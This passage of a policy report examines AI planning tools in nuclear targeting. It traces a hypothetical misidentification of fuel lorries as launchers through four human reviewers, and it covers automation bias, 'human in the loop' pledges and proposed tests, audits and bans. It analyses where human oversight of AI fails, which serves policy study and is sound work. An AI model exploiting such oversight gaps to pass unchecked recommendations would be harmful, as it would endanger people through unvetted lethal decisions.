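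A forecast can also change the events it predicts. Suppose the tool predicts that China will probably attack Guam, so the United States moves its bombers away and puts its missile defences on alert. Chinese commanders might take this as preparation for a larger American attack and fire sooner. If they held back because the bombers had gone, the forecast would look wrong even though it had been useful. The staff would also never learn how China would have responded to the options the President rejected, which makes it hard to improve the tool.

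Staff would also make the strike sound safer by reporting "an 88 per cent chance of no nuclear response" instead of "a 12 per cent chance of nuclear attack", though both describe the same result. Peters's requirement that the forecast be only one input offers some protection if the other inputs are independent. If intelligence analysts and the staff running a wargame used the same language model that produced the forecast, all three inputs could contain the same mistake and appear to confirm it. To detect this, staff would need a record of which model had contributed to each assessment.

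## How planners check AI output and what rules apply

A record of which model contributed to an assessment helps only if someone reads it and has time to act on it. American policy relies on people to catch a program's mistakes, and officials promise that a person will take part in every critical step. How well this works depends on what information each person can see and how much time they have to review it.

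### How an error reaches the President

In this example, during a crisis, an image-recognition program mislabels four fuel lorries at a forest depot as nuclear missile launchers, with 90 per cent confidence. Four people handle the result before anyone orders a strike. The details in the table are hypothetical because the real procedures are classified.

| Person | What they see | Time available | What they can check for themselves | What they can reject |
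|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The image, the label and the confidence level | 3 minutes | Older images, and other sensors if any are in range | The label |
| Planner | A target record and draft options built on it | 20 minutes | Forces, routes, timing and constraints | A target or an option |
| Commander | Three options with damage expectancies and casualty estimates | 10 minutes | The staff's reasoning, by questioning them | Any option |
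| President | A summary of the three options and advice on them | Minutes to days | Very little, except through advisers | All three options |

The analyst is the only person who looks at the vehicles. She asks for a radar image, but the next satellite pass is 40 minutes away, so she accepts the label. The target record now lists the vehicles as launchers confirmed by an analyst. A ranking program moves the depot up the target list, and a drafting program includes it in all three options because the guidance calls for strikes on mobile missiles.

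The planner notices that two bombers need the same tanker and fixes the schedule. The commander rejects one option because it would kill too many civilians, and the program drafts a replacement that also includes the depot. The President turns down the two larger options and chooses the smallest. None of them had a reason to doubt the launchers, and comparing the three options could not reveal the mistake because all of them contained it.

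Extra approvals add little protection if the later reviewers see less. If each of the four people independently had a 50 per cent chance of noticing the mistake, all four would miss it about 6 per cent of the time. If the chances were instead 50 per cent for the analyst, 10 per cent for the planner, 5 per cent for the commander and 1 per cent for the President, all four would miss it 42 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the analyst were the only check.

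A briefing can also omit the uncertainty in the program's identification of a target. Damage expectancy assumes that the target matches its record. If the briefing gives a damage expectancy of 0.90 for a site that has a 90 per cent chance of holding launchers, the chance of damaging real launchers is only 0.81. If an option depends on five such identifications and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are correct is 59 per cent.

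Shanahan wants staff to disclose their use of generative AI, but a President would learn little from a notice that AI contributed to an option, especially once most options carried one. A note on the weakest evidence would be more useful. In this case, an adviser would read that one program identified the launchers from one image, an analyst reviewed the label for three minutes and no other sensor has confirmed it. The adviser could then ask for the radar image before the President chose.

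### Automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without enough checking, takes two forms. A person may act on a wrong recommendation, as the analyst did, or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The second may have happened before the Minab strike, since some CENTCOM personnel expected the software to flag old intelligence. Missed problems are especially hard to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look.

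In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) shares Shanahan's worry that people under stress will trust a computer's advice too readily. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* adds that people may overrate text from generative AI because it seems human. Over time, a person who is supposed to make the final decision ("in the loop") may come to merely observe the program's decisions ("on the loop"), even if no one changes the rules.

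These warnings are plausible, but Shanahan, Kimball and the memo give no measurements of how often trained planners accept bad advice, so the size of the problem in nuclear planning is uncertain.

People can also trust software too little, as some maintenance crews did with failure forecasts. The shipboard trial described in The Cipher Brief is some evidence that training and better software can reduce this problem. But mechanics can often check a warning by inspecting the part, while a nuclear planner may never find out whether a recommendation was sound and so has less chance to learn when to trust the tool.

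An experiment on planners would have to measure both how often they accept bad recommendations and how often they reject good ones. Suppose a tool gives a staff 200 recommendations in an exercise, and testers have made 20 of them wrong. A staff that accepts everything makes the right call 180 times. A more suspicious staff catches 15 of the bad recommendations but also rejects 45 good ones, so it is right only 150 times. The suspicious staff still does better if accepting a bad recommendation is more than three times as harmful as rejecting a good one. That is probably true of a recommendation to strike a target, but it may not be true of a warning that an attack is coming, because rejecting a correct warning could deprive leaders of time they need.

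The same exercise could test ways to reduce automation bias. The analyst could record her own view of the image before seeing the program's label. Supervisors could insert known errors into routine work so that staff keep expecting them. The program could highlight the image features that led to its label, although a detailed explanation might make a wrong label more convincing. Each of these measures takes time, so testers would need to compare staffs working with and without it at the speed of a real crisis.

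### What "informing" a decision means

The pledge Cotton gave the Senate in 2025 came from the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It promises a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a President's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. "Executing" clearly covers carrying out the order. "Informing" seems to cover target ranking and option drafting as well, because they determine which choices the President hears about. But an official could read the pledge more narrowly, arguing that a ranking made months before a crisis is not "critical" or that only the final briefing informs the President.

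The sentence's history suggests that its drafters were thinking mainly about the decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire told ChinaTalk that while working at the White House in mid-2021, he suggested declaring that the United States would not use AI for nuclear decision-making. Pentagon officials found the idea strange and asked why anyone would do that. He thinks the sentence got into the Review partly because those officials had more pressing concerns. A national commission on AI had already recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire thinks people who take the sentence to mean "no AI in NC3" are "profoundly wrong".

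Even the broad reading puts few limits on software. It requires a person to take part in ranking targets, but it doesn't prevent a program from proposing the ranking or specify how carefully the person must check it. All four people in the depot example were in the loop, and an analyst who approved 300 labels in an hour would be too.

Vaddi raised a related problem on ChinaTalk. A President might approve "option 1A", an attack on an adversary's nuclear forces, and autonomous conventional weapons already in the region might then find and strike the individual launchers without anyone approving each target. Vaddi was speculating about weapons perhaps 30 years away, and said that no American nuclear delivery system has this kind of autonomy now.

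In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues criticise the "human-in-the-loop" label for a similar reason. They point out that systems which advise commanders may shape lethal decisions without carrying them out. The paper is about autonomous weapons, but the criticism fits nuclear planning even better, since nearly all the proposed tools would only give advice.

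### Commitments by other governments and by Congress

Other governments have made similar promises, but some cover much less of the planning process than the American one.

| Statement | What it promises or asks for | Does it cover planning? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions | Probably, through "informing" |
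| British, French and US paper, 2022 | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Probably, through "informing" |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including human action in executing the President's decisions | Not directly |
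| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear states should publish policies that keep AI-enabled NC3 under human control and oversight | Yes, where planning tools are part of NC3 |
| Russian report, May 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons | Possibly, but the wording is very general |
| US report, May 2026 | A human in the loop for informing and executing the President's decisions | Probably, through "informing" |

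Britain and France made their commitment in a joint paper with the United States at the United Nations. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI, so the commitment applies whatever tools a staff uses. The paper's phrase "control and involvement" arguably requires more than a human in the loop, because a person can take part in a process without controlling its result. The State Department put almost the same sentence in its draft declaration on responsible military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

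The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the planning before it. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, since it consists of the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting. It is still significant because China, according to McGuire, is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Scharre and Depp call it "a valuable first step."

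In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress set out a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing a President's decision. According to Hays, the section also covers the functioning of weapons and the validation of messages from command authorities. The passage on human action refers only to execution, so it gives less protection against a badly drafted option than the 2022 Review does. Vaddi interprets it as going further than the Review in another way, because it could require a regional commander with delegated authority to take part as well as the President. He adds that Congress encouraged the use of AI for decision support, including combining data from sensors and intelligence sources.

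Attendees at a 2025 workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) noted that four of the five major nuclear states had promised human control, but that there was no agreed understanding of what this meant in practice. Russia's 2026 report adds a fifth promise but doesn't settle what human control means. War on the Rocks argues that preventing AI from taking independent control of nuclear weapons would do little to reduce the real risks of an unintended launch.

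### American policy in late 2026

The Trump administration reaffirmed the human-in-the-loop commitment in May 2026, in a national report for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association. The new wording calls for a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the President's decisions. It keeps the word "informing" but drops the phrase "all actions critical to". The change could widen the commitment, which no longer depends on which actions count as critical, or officials may only have shortened the sentence.

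The reaffirmation matters because the status of the 2022 Review had become unclear. *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he did not plan to write a new review. He considered the policy in the first Trump administration's 2018 review very good. But Vaddi thinks the 2022 Review was probably the first official strategy to discuss AI and nuclear weapons in any detail. If officials had relied on the 2018 review alone, it would have been hard to tell whether the promise still stood.

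The rules around the promise have changed more. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, ordering national security agencies to adopt AI faster. He rescinded the previous memorandum, National Security Memorandum-25, and its "associated guidance", so any nuclear safeguard that existed only in that guidance has lapsed. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, although Trump also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues.

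The memorandum calls for speed, but it also requires agencies to test AI systems and ensure that they are reliable and controllable, and it holds commanders accountable for their lawful use. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) presents it as part of a turn towards caution after an earlier hands-off approach. But the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. That is a weak protection for nuclear planning unless staff correct errors before a strike, because it would be too late once they could observe the outcome.

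The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. Klare connects this to a dispute in which Anthropic tried to stop the Pentagon from using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. For a nuclear staff, the rule would prevent a supplier from changing a planning tool during a crisis. It also means planners can't count on a supplier's own restrictions as a safeguard.

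Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary in June to ask how he would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. The 2023 edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, so a program that only drafts strike options probably falls outside it. But the Air Force has designated NC3 as a weapon system, according to Hays, so an official could argue that the directive does cover such a program.

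General targeting doctrine is moving away from requiring a person at every step. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The doctrine is not specific to nuclear weapons, but targets that software selects under human monitoring could enter plans that combine conventional and nuclear strikes.

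The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon is planning to revise the guidance behind nuclear plans, and that the revisions would emphasise tactical nuclear weapons and limited strike options. Adding limited options would give planners more plans to draft and check, which could strengthen the case for using software.

The promise to keep a human in the loop therefore still applies, but mainly as a policy that a President can change. Kimball considers such policies inadequate for that reason and wants new laws and international agreements.

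### Proposed tests, audits and bans

Attendees at the 2025 workshop knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to put more AI into NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' memo offers one of the more detailed plans for creating them. It proposes three kinds of test:

- Testers would measure how often a model produces false statements, using realistic conditions and data like those it would handle in service.
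- Operators would use the tool in conditions close to a real deployment, including when they were tired, distracted or under pressure.
- Specialists would attack the system in simulations to see how both the software and its operators responded.

STRATCOM would help write the framework with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, and several Pentagon offices. It would then apply the tests with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The memo also recommends adding that office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves military requirements for nuclear weapons.

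These organisations have the necessary access and expertise, but they may not be fully independent. STRATCOM's commanders want AI tools, and the digital office's head has said it is building a network of AI agents to support commanders. The memo also sets no error rate at which officials should refuse a tool. Without a limit agreed in advance, staff who had already invested in a program could accept almost any result.

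Hays takes a stricter view in a January 2026 study, arguing that AI in NC3 must preserve meaningful human control. He describes nuclear surety, the military's approach to keeping the weapons safe and under control, as leaving no margin for error. Weapons must always work when the President orders their use and never otherwise. That standard is easier to apply to a warhead than to an AI program's advice. A warhead that explodes without an order has plainly failed, but planners could disagree over whether a program was wrong to rank a target third instead of fifth. Hays also says too many organisations share responsibility for NC3, which could make it unclear who has the authority to reject a tool.

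Other proposals rely on agreements between countries or on outside scrutiny. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle that humans hold launch authority into operational safeguards. The association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for regular reports from military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and for independent audits. Auditors would need clearance to see classified plans, and nuclear states would be reluctant to let foreigners examine anything that revealed their targets.

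Kimball says nuclear states should not use AI-assisted software to select targets for war plans, or to choose new targets once a nuclear war has begun, however well the software does in tests. Under his proposal, they would report on their other uses of AI in nuclear command to a standing group of government experts. A ban avoids having to set an acceptable error rate, but it needs a clear definition of "select". A program that finds launchers in images does not formally choose targets, but it affects which launchers planners can target.

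Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that a system should get extra oversight if it depends on machine learning in ways that create AI-specific risks, and if that machine learning contributes to decisions or advice on using lethal force. These criteria would cover the image classifier in the depot example but not a conventional weapon-assignment program, although a wrong target value could make that program's plan just as harmful. A nuclear staff would therefore need a separate check on the inputs to its older software.

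Officials could set a numerical limit for planning tools, such as refusing any tool if more than 1 per cent of the serious errors that testers planted reached the commander's briefing. If staff caught all of 300 planted errors, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent. If one error got through, they would need about 475 trials in total for the same confidence. In the depot example, the analyst, planner and commander had a combined 33 minutes. At that pace, 300 trials would take 165 hours, or about four working weeks for one team. That is a short time to spend testing a tool that could influence nuclear plans.

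The result would apply only to the version tested and to the kinds of error testers had thought of. Trump's memorandum calls for giving staff the most advanced models "without delay", and a new model could make different mistakes. STRATCOM would have to repeat the trials after a major update or keep using the older model until it had finished them. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing and verification, due by 3 October 2026, and plans for an AI test range. These could make repeated trials easier if officials design some of them for nuclear planning.

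### The case against strict limits

Supporters of adoption can reply that human planners also make serious mistakes. People left the record of the Minab school uncorrected for years, and the SIOP-63 staff produced a plan that broke its own fallout limits. On ChinaTalk, McGuire said AI would be hugely beneficial for early warning and detection. Vaddi said the American system has always tried to give a President as much time and as reliable information as possible, so a tool that improved either would serve that purpose. The article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also describes potential benefits in planning and predictive maintenance, provided that people keep control of critical decisions.

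Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, gives the example of using AI to check sensor readings for signs of malfunctioning equipment. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so a rule against this use might leave leaders with worse information. She also warns that AI may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a real threat.

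ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, suggested that within five to ten years AI agents might do a lot of intelligence and targeting work better than a "sleep-deprived 25-year-old". Vaddi thought that was probably right, but said that whether to use nuclear weapons would remain a political decision. A program could become very good at identifying launchers and still be unable to judge whether destroying them is worth the risk of a wider war.

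If supporters are right, the fairest test compares staffs with and without the tool. Suppose staffs working alone let 8 per cent of planted errors through, and staffs using the tool let 5 per cent through. The tool would fail a 1 per cent limit, but rejecting it would let more errors through. Testers would need about 1,050 planted errors with each method for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. They would also have to check which errors got through, because a tool that caught many small scheduling mistakes but occasionally put the same false target in every option could lower the overall error rate and still make the plans more dangerous.

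A narrower rule than Kimball's ban, allowing staff to use AI to question targets but not to add them, might keep some of the benefits. In the depot example, a checking program might have shown that fuel lorries often parked there and that nobody had ever seen a launcher at the site. The rule would not remove automation bias, though. If the program had found nothing wrong, the analyst might have taken that as confirmation and reviewed the image for one minute instead of three.
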